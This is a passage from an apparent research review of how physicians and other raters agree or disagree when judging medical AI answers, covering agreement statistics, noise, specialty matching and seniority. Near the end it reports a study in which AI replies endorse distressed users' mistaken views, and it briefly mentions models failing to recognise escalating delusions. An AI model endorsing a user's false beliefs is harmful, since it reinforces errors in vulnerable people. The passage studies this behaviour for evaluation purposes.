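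One of their additional checks suggests that physicians do have individual standards. When they let each physician be strict about some criteria and lenient about others, the new term accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion. This was around 8% of the total variance, more than three times as much as general leniency. If some models do better on the criteria that one group of physicians takes seriously, that group will favour those models.

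The sample also cannot show whether a split comes from one physician's unusual views or from wider disagreement among physicians, because almost every split is between two raters, with no majority. No physician judged the same case twice, so some splits may reflect a hurried or careless reading that the same person would have reversed the next day. Volunteers with less practice than these physicians may well differ more in strictness.

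### From near-perfect agreement to none

Other studies have found much higher and much lower agreement. Three specialists gave very similar scores in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026). *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* (Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues, 2026) found almost no agreement among eight clinicians who rated answers about emergency care. Agreement was between these extremes among the 20 clinicians in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, the German physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), and the Swiss intensive-care specialists in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine* (Klug,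 Burger and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Raters | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 | Score the accuracy of 175 answers from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.85 |
| Philipp and colleagues | 10 | Mark 1,000 exam answers correct or incorrect, with a reference answer in view | Cohen's kappa 0.61 |
| *MedHELM* | 20 | Rate 31 clinical notes and 25 answers to patients for accuracy, completeness and clarity | ICC 0.43 |
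| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 | Mark criteria as met or not met | Cohen's kappa about 0.36 (approximation) |
| Klug and colleagues | 8 | Choose between two answers to each of 200 questions | Fleiss' kappa 0.30 |
| Gerhardinger and colleagues | 8 | Rate the answers to 15 questions for completeness, empathy, clarity and length | ICC −0.18 to 0.05 |

The coefficients are not strictly comparable, so small differences in the table mean little. Borgohain and Mariathas compare their 2.4% with MedHELM's 0.43 and suggest that HealthBench's yes-or-no format may have limited the variation. But the 2.4% is an ICC for raters, while the 0.43 measures agreement about answers. The approximate kappa of 0.36 is the fairer comparison with MedHELM's 0.43, and by that measure agreement in the two studies is fairly similar.

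#### The range of quality

The range of quality among the answers probably explains much of the contrast between the top and bottom of the table. An ICC for answers is the share of the total variance in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, so it depends on how much the answers differ. Suppose the raters' disagreement has a variance of 0.3. If the answers' quality has a variance of 1.7, the ICC is 0.85. If the answers are all about equally good, with a variance of 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.25, even though the raters are just as consistent as before.

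The seven models Zhao and colleagues tested ranged in average accuracy from 4.77 out of 5 for GPT-4 to 2.64 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Specialists can easily tell apart answers that differ this much in quality. The scores for GPT-4's answers had a standard deviation of only 0.25, so the ICC would probably have been much lower if the specialists had rated GPT-4 alone.

Gerhardinger and colleagues' raters had much less to distinguish. The three chatbots were all told to be concise, clear and empathetic in at most 150 words, and the raters judged the three answers to each question together, which hid any differences between the models. Between 65% and 79% of ratings were favourable, depending on the quality being rated. The ICCs therefore measure whether the clinicians agreed on which *questions* had received better sets of answers, not whether they agreed on the chatbots. The clinicians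 may have shared some preference, since they picked ChatGPT's answer as the best 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Gerhardinger and colleagues advise caution because, with so few raters, a few different scores could change the result.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gives an even clearer example of the same effect. Four raters scored how far different models recognised a user's delusions on each day of a long exchange. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, reached 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was negative for four models that never left the lowest stage of recognition, even though the raters agreed more about those four than about any others.

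In Klug and colleagues' study, the same medical model, Meditron-3, wrote both answers to every question, so the specialists were often choosing between similar texts, and a kappa of 0.30 is unsurprising. Comparisons between today's leading models are also likely to be close. Low agreement means that a ranking needs many votes, but in close comparisons it does not prove that the raters are incompetent.

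#### The task and the scale

The same people can agree well on one task and badly on another. Philipp and colleagues' ten physicians reached a kappa of 0.61 on whether an answer was correct, but an alpha of 0.21 on whether the question was easy, medium or hard. They had a reference answer to help them judge correctness, but only their own experience to help them judge difficulty. They could also abstain from judging an answer when they lacked the expertise. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of those to the hardest, and the kappa excludes these abstentions. Physicians would probably agree less if they all had to vote on every answer.

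In the same study, raw agreement was higher for Gemma 3 4B than for the larger Gemma 3 27B (89.1% vs. 82.9%), but kappa was slightly lower (0.62 vs. 0.66), because the smaller model was wrong most of the time.

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, tested experimentally how the rating task affects agreement. Six physicians rated whole answers to patients' questions and, separately, rated answers one sentence at a time. The figures below are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would spread ratings evenly across the options, so it tends to be higher than Cohen's kappa when most answers are good.

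| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A physician can check a factual claim in a single sentence, but needs the whole answer to decide whether it addresses the question. Agreement on warnings about risk was low whether raters judged whole answers or single sentences, perhaps because they must think of what the answer should have said. The method also affected the ranking. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness and GPT-4's scored 0.92 when raters judged them whole, but the scores were 0.99 and 0.98 when raters judged each sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians' shorter answers lose marks for reasons unrelated to correctness when raters judge them whole.

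Finer scales leave more room for disagreement. The 15 clinicians who tested the OMNI rubric used a four-point scale with a "not applicable" option, and gave the same rating in 30.8% to 53.4% of comparisons, depending on the type of material. Combining "agree" with "strongly agree", and the two negative ratings with each other, raised agreement to between 59.3% and 79.6%. Many of these clinicians shared an opinion but differed in how strongly they held it. A similar problem may have affected *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, in which 41 physicians and pharmacists rated ClinicalKey AI, a commercial tool for clinicians. They judged 95.5% of the answers correct, but pairs of raters reached consensus in 60.6% of evaluations.

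#### Training

Training seems to improve agreement less than one might hope, though none of these studies compared trained and untrained raters on the same answers. The OMNI assessors had detailed written guidance and, where necessary, a calibration meeting, but still often chose different ratings. Philipp and colleagues' physicians agreed fairly well with written guidelines but no calibration. HealthBench's physicians had plenty of practice, yet their approximate kappa was only 0.36.

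A shared background may do more to raise agreement. Zhao and colleagues' three raters were all paediatric blood and cancer specialists who held leading roles at centres for vascular anomalies and had published on the rare diseases being asked about. One of them had also chosen the questions. They probably already had much the same idea of a correct answer. Their scores are therefore a good guide to expert opinion on those diseases, but such a high ICC would be hard to reproduce with a varied group of clinicians.

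### Disagreement elsewhere in medicine

Clinicians also disagree about patients and test results. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the diagnoses of more than 100 pathologists with those of a panel of three experts. The pathologists matched the panel in 5,194 of 6,900 readings, or 75.3%. They matched it 96% of the time for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells that are not cancer. Elmore and colleagues chose difficult specimens, so disagreement in everyday practice is probably lower. The pattern still resembles the one in HealthBench, with good agreement on clear cases and poor agreement on borderline ones.

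Surgeons also agree much more on some cases than on others. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which Rutkow and others asked surgeons whether particular patients needed surgery. Over 95% of the surgeons agreed in eight of the nine control cases. In the 19 test cases, agreement exceeded 90% only five times and fell below 70% eight times.

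Written criteria do not guarantee agreement either. Psychiatrists diagnose from an official manual, the DSM-5, but in field trials cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, kappa was only 0.28 for major depression, though it was between 0.60 and 0.79 for some other diagnoses. HealthBench's figure of about 0.36 is therefore low but not unusual for medical judgement, and a better rubric might not raise it much.

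### Three kinds of noise

Dlugos and colleagues sort such disagreements with a scheme from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. **Level noise** is the difference between raters' average scores, which reflects how lenient each rater is. **Pattern noise** arises when a rater reacts differently from colleagues to particular cases. Some of it is stable. For example, a physician who always wants head injuries examined will mark down every answer that recommends waiting. The rest is **occasion noise**, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness or haste.

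Dlugos and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of medical decisions and found level noise in eight and pattern noise in seven. Of those seven, five showed stable pattern noise and three showed occasion noise. We can't tell from these counts which kind of noise is larger. The original researchers had not used these categories, so the reviewers had to classify each study themselves.

Level noise accounts for 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench ratings. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of the 81.8% residual as pattern and occasion noise, which overstates both because the residual also includes real differences between answers. They guess that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, but they have no repeated ratings to test this.

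Studies that did repeat the question suggest that occasion noise can be large when a case is borderline. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists who saw the same biopsies again after six months repeated their diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% for atypia. On these borderline specimens, they agreed with their own earlier diagnoses hardly more often than Elmore and colleagues' pathologists agreed with the experts. In Rutkow's survey, at least a fifth of the surgeons' opinions changed over time in 12 of the 19 test cases.

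There is much less evidence about AI answers. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians rated six answers a second time at the end. When they judged whole answers, they repeated their rating 97.2% of the time for correctness, 86.1% for relevance and 47.2% for communication of risks. Six answers are too few for firm conclusions, but the physicians were least consistent in rating communication of risks, which was also where they disagreed most with one another.

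The kinds of noise affect a ranking differently. Level noise can be a problem when a small panel gives scores. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, one rater averaged 2.47 on the main scale while the others averaged 2.09 to 2.21, although taking the median of the four scores removed the effect of this difference. Occasion noise shrinks as votes accumulate, because physicians' hasty votes are about as likely to favor model A as model B.

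Averaging several raters' scores also makes the ratings of individual answers more reliable. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of n raters is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). If r is about 0.36, as in HealthBench, the reliability would be 0.63 with three raters and 0.85 with ten.

That formula assumes a representative panel. If the panel is unrepresentative, stable pattern noise does not average out. HealthBench's verdicts are not enough to determine how much of physicians' disagreement is stable in this way. To find out, researchers would need to have the same physicians judge the same answers twice and record which AI model wrote each answer.

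## Does it matter whether the rater is a specialist in the question's field?

A neurologist and a family physician may judge the same answer about headaches differently. Many organisers therefore use specialty matching, giving each question to a rater who practises in its field. In *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions on cases that need several specialists, six physicians rated only cases from their own clinical domains. Google has moved away from specialty matching in its studies of AMIE, an experimental AI system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. In an earlier study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, three specialists in the relevant field rated each consultation. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which covers a version that talks to patients by video, used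 20 primary care physicians instead.

### Arguments for and against matching

The main argument for matching raters to questions by specialty is that specialists catch errors other clinicians miss. In a comment that Wu and colleagues collected on MedArena, one voter rejected an answer about a microscope image because the model had described a balloon-shaped structure that wasn't there. The image showed a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, and few physicians outside pathology or neurology could have recognized the error. Specialists also keep up with changes in their field. Another voter cited a 2024 guideline update on when to start bicarbonate supplements, which a physician in a different field might not have read.

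Matching the rater's specialty to the question makes most sense for problems that a generalist would refer to a specialist. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, subspecialists compared general cardiologists' assessments made with and without AMIE. The subspecialists preferred the AI-assisted assessment in 46.7% of 107 pairs and the unassisted one in 32.7%. General cardiologists would probably have been less useful judges, because they refer complex cases to subspecialists.

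But the people who use medical AI are often generalists. An answer that satisfies a cardiologist may assume equipment or training that a small practice doesn't have. Nagda and colleagues chose primary care physicians to judge primary care telemedicine consultations because they considered them more appropriate peers. Feng and colleagues, who matched their panel of 149 physicians by specialty, concede that matching is best for judging accuracy but may make ratings of clinical utility worse.

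Specialists may also apply standards that suit their own patients but not a generalist's. Suppose a hypothetical test detects 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. If 30% of the patients referred to a specialist have the disease, about 79% of positive results are correct. If only 2% of a family physician's patients with the same symptom have it, about 16% are correct, and most patients who test positive go through further tests for a disease they don't have. The specialist might therefore reasonably mark down an answer that omits the test, while the family physician might reasonably mark down one that recommends it.

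A good rubric can supply some of the knowledge that a generalist lacks. Nagda and colleagues' raters marked each consultation against a 20-point list written for that case, and the researchers had set the correct diagnosis in advance. The raters judged AMIE at least as good as primary care physicians, and the specialists in the earlier study also preferred it on 30 of 32 measures. But the two studies tested different versions of AMIE on different cases, so comparing them doesn't show how the choice of raters affected the ratings.

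### Specialists and non-specialists on the same answers

Isolating the effect of the raters' specialty requires specialists and non-specialists to judge the same answers. Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026), in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, did this for cardiac amyloidosis, a buildup of abnormal protein in the heart. They gave GPT-4 the Japanese guidelines on the disease and compared its answers with those of five cardiologists. Ten non-cardiologist physicians wrote the 71 questions. These ten physicians and three cardiologists who had not written answers then read every pair of answers, without knowing the source, and had to choose one.

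The non-specialists chose the AI's answer 81.1% of the time and the cardiologists 83.6%. Individual non-specialists ranged from 31.0% to 97.2%: one preferred the human answer on 49 of the 71 questions, and another on only two. The 2.5-point difference between the groups is much smaller than the differences among the non-specialists. Still, three cardiologists are too few to rule out a moderate difference between specialists and non-specialists in general.

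One side also won four times out of five, and most panels will name the same winner when the margin is that wide. The groups might have disagreed about two closely matched models. Fujiki and colleagues also asked the groups to score different qualities. The non-specialists scored relevance to the question and clinical usefulness, while the cardiologists scored accuracy, consistency with guidelines, reasoning, completeness and freedom from bias. This division is sensible and addresses the main argument on each side, but it means we cannot tell from the scores whether the cardiologists noticed errors that the others missed.

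*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the study of difficult drug questions, has better evidence on errors. Evaluators at three levels of expertise judged the same 70 pairs of answers.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found factual errors in the chatbot's answers | Found factual errors in the physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
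| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

Evaluators at the three levels of expertise agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha 0.94) but much less on which answers contained errors (0.49). Experts reported the most errors in both sets, as the argument for matching predicts, although the advanced level reported fewer than the beginners. These are the evaluators' own reports, so the experts may have been quicker to call something wrong. The level of expertise made no difference here to a ranking by votes, but it could matter a great deal for a question about safety, since the expert verdict favored the physician's answer every time even though about one in six of those answers seemed to contain a factual error.

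Specialists in a question's field sometimes give higher scores than other clinicians. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025) collected answers from ChatGPT-4 and two specialists to 25 questions that patients with inflammatory bowel disease commonly ask. Six experts in the disease and six other gastroenterologists, all co-authors of the paper, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The experts gave an average of 4.32 and the others 3.95. The gap was widest for reliability (4.05 against 3.40) and accuracy (4.44 against 3.96). De Cristofaro and colleagues contradict these results in their discussion, where they write that the experts were more critical and that the other group often gave higher scores.

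The gap is a difference in leniency. The averages combine ChatGPT's answers with the doctors', so they do not show whether the two groups of raters would have ranked the sources differently. With six raters in each group, one or two generous people could also account for much of the gap. *Assessment of a Large Language Model’s Responses to Questions and Cases*, an older study of glaucoma and retina questions, found that specialists and trainees scored differently but that both rated a chatbot above human specialists. Trainees differ from specialists in experience as well as knowledge of the field, so this is only indirect evidence about matching raters to the question's field.

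Agreement between specialties can also be uninformative. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, had vascular surgeons check chatbots' answers to patients against clinical guidelines. An anaesthesiologist then scored 25 of these answers, on topics such as heart risk, blood thinners and anaesthesia, without seeing the surgeons' scores. The two specialties agreed on 24 of the 25. But the surgeons had given full marks to all but one of the 25, so a rater who gave every answer full marks without reading it would have agreed with them just as often.

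### Three specialties and one cancer

Several specialties treat oral cancer, so a study can compare how they rate the same answers. İzgi, İzgi and Mordağ Çiçek (2026), in *A comparative analysis of large language models*, put 20 questions to ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V4. Eleven medical oncologists, ten ear, nose and throat (ENT) doctors and ten oral surgeons scored all the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

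The specialties' scores differed significantly on only one question, about the age and sex of people who get the disease. The ENT doctors averaged 3.43 on it, the oral surgeons 3.97 and the oncologists 4.03 (p = 0.042). This difference may be due to chance, because 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold produce one false positive on average.

İzgi and colleagues appear to have averaged each rater's scores for the three models before comparing the specialties, so this finding concerns only how leniently each specialty rated. The test would not detect whether one specialty favoured a different model from the other specialties. Their separate results for each specialty are more useful for that. The table shows the average of those results over all 20 questions and the number of questions on which each specialty's scores differed significantly between models.

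| Raters | Gemini | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Questions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral surgeons | 4.19 | 3.96 | 3.87 | 6 |
| ENT doctors | 4.04 | 3.68 | 3.57 | 13 |
| Medical oncologists | 4.06 | 3.79 | 3.93 | 3 |

All three specialties ranked Gemini first. The oncologists put DeepSeek ahead of ChatGPT and the other two specialties did the reverse, but the gaps of 0.1 to 0.14 points are too small to mean much with ten or eleven raters. The specialties disagreed more on some individual questions. DeepSeek's answer on where oral cancers most often occur averaged 2.20 among the ENT doctors, 3.20 among the oral surgeons and 3.82 among the oncologists. ENT doctors routinely examine mouths and throats, so they may have spotted a mistake that the oncologists missed, but the raters' reasons are unknown.

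A group of raters who agree closely needs fewer members to show a significant difference, whether or not their shared opinion is right, so the last column doesn't establish that ENT doctors were the most discerning. They agreed more with one another on some questions. On the link between oral cancer and the human papillomavirus, they gave ChatGPT an average of 2.90 (standard deviation 0.32) and Gemini 4.80 (0.42). The oncologists also preferred Gemini, by 4.45 to 3.45, but their scores for ChatGPT had a standard deviation of 1.44, and the differences between the models were not significant.

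No generalists took part, and the scale covers general quality, flow and usefulness to patients. İzgi and colleagues acknowledge that the scale does not check clinical correctness. The study suggests that neighbouring specialties can agree on a favourite model, but it did not test whether specialists catch more errors than generalists.

### The specialty tests in HealthBench

HealthBench has far more ratings, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's field. After a language model sorted the questions into 26 specialties, they assumed each physician's field was the specialty that physician had graded most. Physicians grading in their inferred field disagreed with colleagues about as often as those grading outside it (p = 0.40).

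The method often assigns physicians the wrong specialty. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases came from the assigned specialty. Family medicine and internal medicine supplied 41% of all questions, so a cardiologist who graded a typical mix would have been labeled a family physician or an internist.

Mislabelling which cases fall in a physician's own field can hide a real effect. Suppose physicians disagree in 18% of cases when they grade in their own field and in 24% when they don't, but only 60% of the cases labelled "own field" and 40% of those labelled "other field" are actually in their own field. The observed rates would be 20.4% and 21.6%, so a difference of six percentage points would shrink to 1.2. Borgohain and Mariathas call their test underpowered and say that a real effect could exist.

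The test measures whether raters agree, not whether they are right, so accurate labels would not have settled the question either. Two dermatologists who both miss a mistake in a cardiology answer agree just as much as two cardiologists who both catch it. To find out whether specialists judge better, researchers would need to give both groups answers with known errors and count how many each group caught.

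Borgohain and Mariathas also compared disagreement rates across medical specialties. The rates varied more than chance would explain (p = 0.005 in an overall test), but none of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, 300 tests would produce about 15 false alarms. Vascular surgery had the highest disagreement rate, 31.8%, but with only 44 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%. The rate was 25.0% for ophthalmology, with 508 cases, and 20.8% for family medicine, with 6,011.

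These specialties describe the questions, not the physicians who rated the answers. The comparison tests whether, for example, physicians disagree more on eye questions than on family medicine questions. The results don't show whether an ophthalmologist or a psychiatrist rated the eye questions.

### Why rankings by specialty are fragile

MedArena's results by specialty are also grouped by the question's field rather than the rater's. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort the questions into six fields and listed the model with the highest win rate in each. The 95% intervals below come from the Wilson formula, which suits proportions in small samples.

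| Field of the question | Leading model | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General internal medicine | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85 of 132 | 64% | 56% to 72% |
| Other specialties | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74 of 111 | 67% | 57% to 75% |
| Infectious diseases | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20 of 30 | 67% | 49% to 81% |
| Cardiology | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20 of 27 | 74% | 55% to 87% |
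| Imaging | GPT-4o | 16 of 24 | 67% | 47% to 82% |
| Neurology and neuropsychiatry | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 13 | 62% | 36% to 82% |

The neurology interval is so wide that Gemini 2.5 Pro might be excellent or ordinary in that field. The interval includes the average win rate of the ten models on the main leaderboard, which is about 38%. That average is below 50% apparently because ties count as comparisons without a win.

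Choosing the best of many small samples also makes the winner look better than it is. If twelve models were equally good at neurology, and each had a 40% chance of winning each of its 13 comparisons, a particular model would win eight or more only about 10% of the time. But if the models' results were independent, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of the twelve would win that many and wrongly appear to be especially good at neurology.

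Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking leads every field except imaging and neurology, the two fields where the leader has the fewest comparisons. A hospital that chose GPT-4o for its radiologists because of its lead in imaging might be responding to noise. The imaging category also combines radiology with pathology and includes questions with and without pictures.

Even with more votes, the table could not separate the effect of the question's field from the effect of the rater's field. Gemini 2.5 Pro might answer neurology questions unusually well, or the clinicians who ask them might like its style on any subject. Those clinicians need not be neurologists.

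Matching raters to their specialty does not solve this problem, because both the questions and the raters then differ between fields. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, specialists in fields such as paediatrics, general surgery and internal medicine each rated ChatGPT's answers in their own field, and the scores did not differ significantly between fields. If the paediatric answers had scored lower, they might have been worse, or the paediatricians might have been stricter. The lack of a significant difference is also ambiguous, because lenient raters can give weak answers the same scores that stricter raters give better ones.

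Matched panels also have few physicians in each specialty. *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* used 180 questions supplied by 33 physicians from 17 specialties, or about two physicians and eleven questions per specialty. Feng and colleagues' panel averages about five physicians for each of its 30 specialties, and they warn that their data are too limited to estimate a model's performance within any single specialty.

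A study can separate the effect of the question's field from that of the rater's field only if some clinicians judge answers outside their own field. For example, neurologists and family physicians could rate answers to the same set of neurology and family medicine questions. If both groups favoured a model only on the neurology questions, the model would probably be better at neurology. If the neurologists favoured it on both kinds of question and the family physicians on neither, the difference would come from the raters' tastes. If only the neurologists favoured it, and only on neurology questions, they might be seeing something that the family physicians missed.

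That design would need more than 1,500 comparisons for a single pair of models, nearly as many as MedArena collected for all twelve of its models in eight months. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 380 comparisons, and the design needs four such estimates, one for each combination of rater group and question set.

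## Do years of practice, profession and country change the verdict?

Physicians do not reliably improve with time, though organisers may assume that senior physicians make the best judges. *Systematic review* (2005) covers 62 evaluations of how medical knowledge or quality of care varied with a physician's age or years in practice. In 32 of them, performance declined with experience on every outcome, and in another 13 it declined on some. Thirteen found no relationship, and two found that performance rose and then fell. Only two found that performance simply improved with experience on any outcome. The results were similar in the studies with the most objective measures.

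Age itself may not be the cause. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* explains that older physicians may have weaker memories, but they also trained longer ago, under standards that have since changed, and some have narrowed their practice. They have also seen more patients. Studies can rarely separate these changes because they happen together. *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* cites a US study in which older hospital patients died more often under older doctors than under younger ones in the same hospital, except when the doctor treated many patients. If regular practice explains that exception, a panel might gain more by checking that its members still see patients than by requiring 20 years' experience.

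Judging a research abstract is closer to judging an AI system's answer than treating patients is, because the reader has to notice when a confidently written text goes beyond its evidence. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, older physicians were worse at this. Physicians who had led research projects were good at spotting overstated conclusions, but they also tended to be too critical of sound abstracts. A panel of academic physicians might similarly catch more exaggeration in AI answers but reject more good ones.

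Seniority seems to matter little when the task has fixed rules. In *Automating Clavien–Dindo classification with large language models in percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Perrone, Danilovic and colleagues, 2026), six attending urologists and 15 residents graded complications after kidney stone surgery on an eight-level scale. Their agreement with the reference grades, measured by a statistic that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.96 for the attendings and 0.95 for the residents (p = 0.3). The attendings had an advantage, because the reference for about half of the 137 items was their own most common answer. For the other half, the reference was a published consensus, which the typical resident matched exactly 74% of the time and the typical attending 70%.

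Years in practice did not predict agreement with the reference either (p = 0.7), but Perrone and colleagues tested this only among the six attendings, who had a median of 17 years' experience. With six people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to reach significance, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The urologists were also grading cases using definitions they had received beforehand, which leaves much less room for personal preference than judging whether an AI answer is good.

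### Junior and senior raters of AI answers

The most informative comparison comes from a hospital in Chengdu, China. Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, had 23 paediatric urology staff rank five models' answers to ten questions from parents about surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis. Nine raters had junior titles, seven intermediate and seven senior. They gave the best answer 5 points and the worst 1 on each of six qualities. Because every rater gave out the same 15 points each time, the groups could differ in which models they favoured but not in leniency.

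Junior, intermediate and senior raters scored the models differently. The median score for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4 among junior raters and 5 among intermediate and senior raters. OpenEvidence, the specialised medical tool, had a median of 2 among junior and intermediate raters and 1 among seniors. All three groups ranked the models in the same order, with Gemini first and OpenEvidence last, but the gap between those two was widest among seniors.

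This would change the distances between models on a leaderboard. If junior raters preferred one model to another 65% of the time and senior raters preferred it 80% of the time, its lead on the 400-point scale would be about 110 points with a junior panel and 240 with a senior one. A shift of that size could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

Kang and colleagues suggest that senior raters were more alert to fabricated citations or had stricter clinical standards. The first explanation fits badly, because all of OpenEvidence's citations were genuine. Chance could also explain the results, since grouping the ratings in eight ways for each of five models gives about 40 comparisons. However, the trend for Gemini (p < 0.001) is probably too strong to be chance. The panel was also open to nurses, and the paper does not report their ratings separately. If most of the nurses had junior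 titles, some of the apparent effect of seniority could be due to profession.

Smaller studies mostly show differences in leniency, but not always in the same direction. In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models*, four junior residents gave two models an average of 4.15 out of 5 and three senior residents gave them 4.08, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Consultants in *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment* were much more generous to an AI tool than residents and fellows were, with averages of 4.39 and 3.51 for diagnostic precision. The paper attributes this gap to the consultants' more stringent criteria, even though they gave the higher scores. Both results provide little evidence about rankings, because the first comparison pooled the two models' scores and the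 second covered a single tool.

The three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* had one, four and 23 years of experience. The most senior evaluator reported the most errors, but may have been stricter than most and was also the only specialist in clinical pharmacology, the field of the questions. All three recognised nearly every chatbot answer as AI-generated, which may help explain why they agreed so closely on the winner.

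*Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026) had more raters but few senior ones. Each of 52 physicians ranked answers from GPT-4, Meta AI and a human physician to three Reddit questions. GPT-4's average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.58 among physicians with less than five years in practice and 1.75 among those with more than 15. Only nine physicians had more than 15 years in practice, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Physicians at every level of experience ranked the human answers last.

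Seniority does not guarantee agreement either. In *CDTD-Agent*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 senior Chinese clinicians to score six care plans for one patient with diabetes, four written by AI systems and two by physicians. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.771 for the appropriateness of Western treatment but only 0.045 for diagnosis. Much of this contrast arises because the plans' average scores varied more for treatment (1.37 to 4.07) than for diagnosis (3.70 to 4.33). Still, the scores for GPT-4o's diagnosis had a standard deviation of 1.12 on a five-point scale, which is a wide spread for 30 people of similar rank.

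Averaging over all 30 clinicians raised the ICC to 0.585 for diagnosis and 0.990 for treatment. Zhang and colleagues had no junior panel for comparison, but in the urology study, attendings agreed with one another about as closely as residents did (0.94 and 0.93).

### Physicians and other clinicians

It is harder to tell whether nurses, pharmacists and physicians judge AI answers differently, because a panel's results may combine the professions. MedArena's public ranking, for example, pools votes from physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A panel drawn from one profession doesn't show how another would rate the same answers. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated an AI answer above a human one for accuracy and completeness. They compared only one pair of answers, the AI's was about five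 times as long, and physicians might well have rated the pair the same way.

Professions could plausibly differ in their ratings, since each is used to looking for different problems. A pharmacist may be quicker to notice a dangerous combination of drugs, while a nurse may notice that an answer doesn't explain what to monitor overnight. If one model is better on drugs and another on practical instructions, pharmacists and nurses could reasonably rank them in opposite order.

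The intended reader's profession matters too. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Kenyan nurses wrote the questions, 51 doctors answered them, and six family physicians rated the answers. Most of the doctors had less than a year's experience, while the raters had 10 to 16 years. The researchers asked the doctors to give practical guidance to a nurse, who would already know the basics. The doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, compared with medians of 377 to 1,015 for the models.

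The family physicians scored the doctors' answers low for omitting critical information, at an average of 2.58 out of 5. The nurses did not rate the answers, so the results show only what experienced physicians think a nurse should read. Nurses might also have wanted the missing information, or they might have preferred a short instruction to a thousand words in a busy clinic.

### Clinicians and laypeople

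Comparisons with laypeople give a better idea of what clinical training adds. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had 94 US adults and two clinically trained raters assess AI replies to people in distress, using nearly the same rubric. The trained raters came from a university counselling programme, so they may not have been licensed clinicians. Both groups recorded whether a reply soothed the user, reframed the situation, or endorsed the user's view of it, for example by agreeing that a friend had behaved badly. Endorsement can sound kind but reinforce a mistaken view.

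About three laypeople rated each reply. The last two columns of the table compare their majority verdict with the trained raters' verdict in cases where both trained raters agreed.

| Behaviour | Agreement between trained raters (kappa) | Reliability of one lay rater (ICC) | Present, and laypeople noticed it | Absent, and laypeople said so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% | 59% |
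| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

The laypeople missed 12 of 30 endorsements, and these were probably the more obvious ones, since both trained raters had spotted them. But the trained raters agreed with each other on endorsement with a kappa of only 0.40, so the behaviour is hard to recognise even with training.

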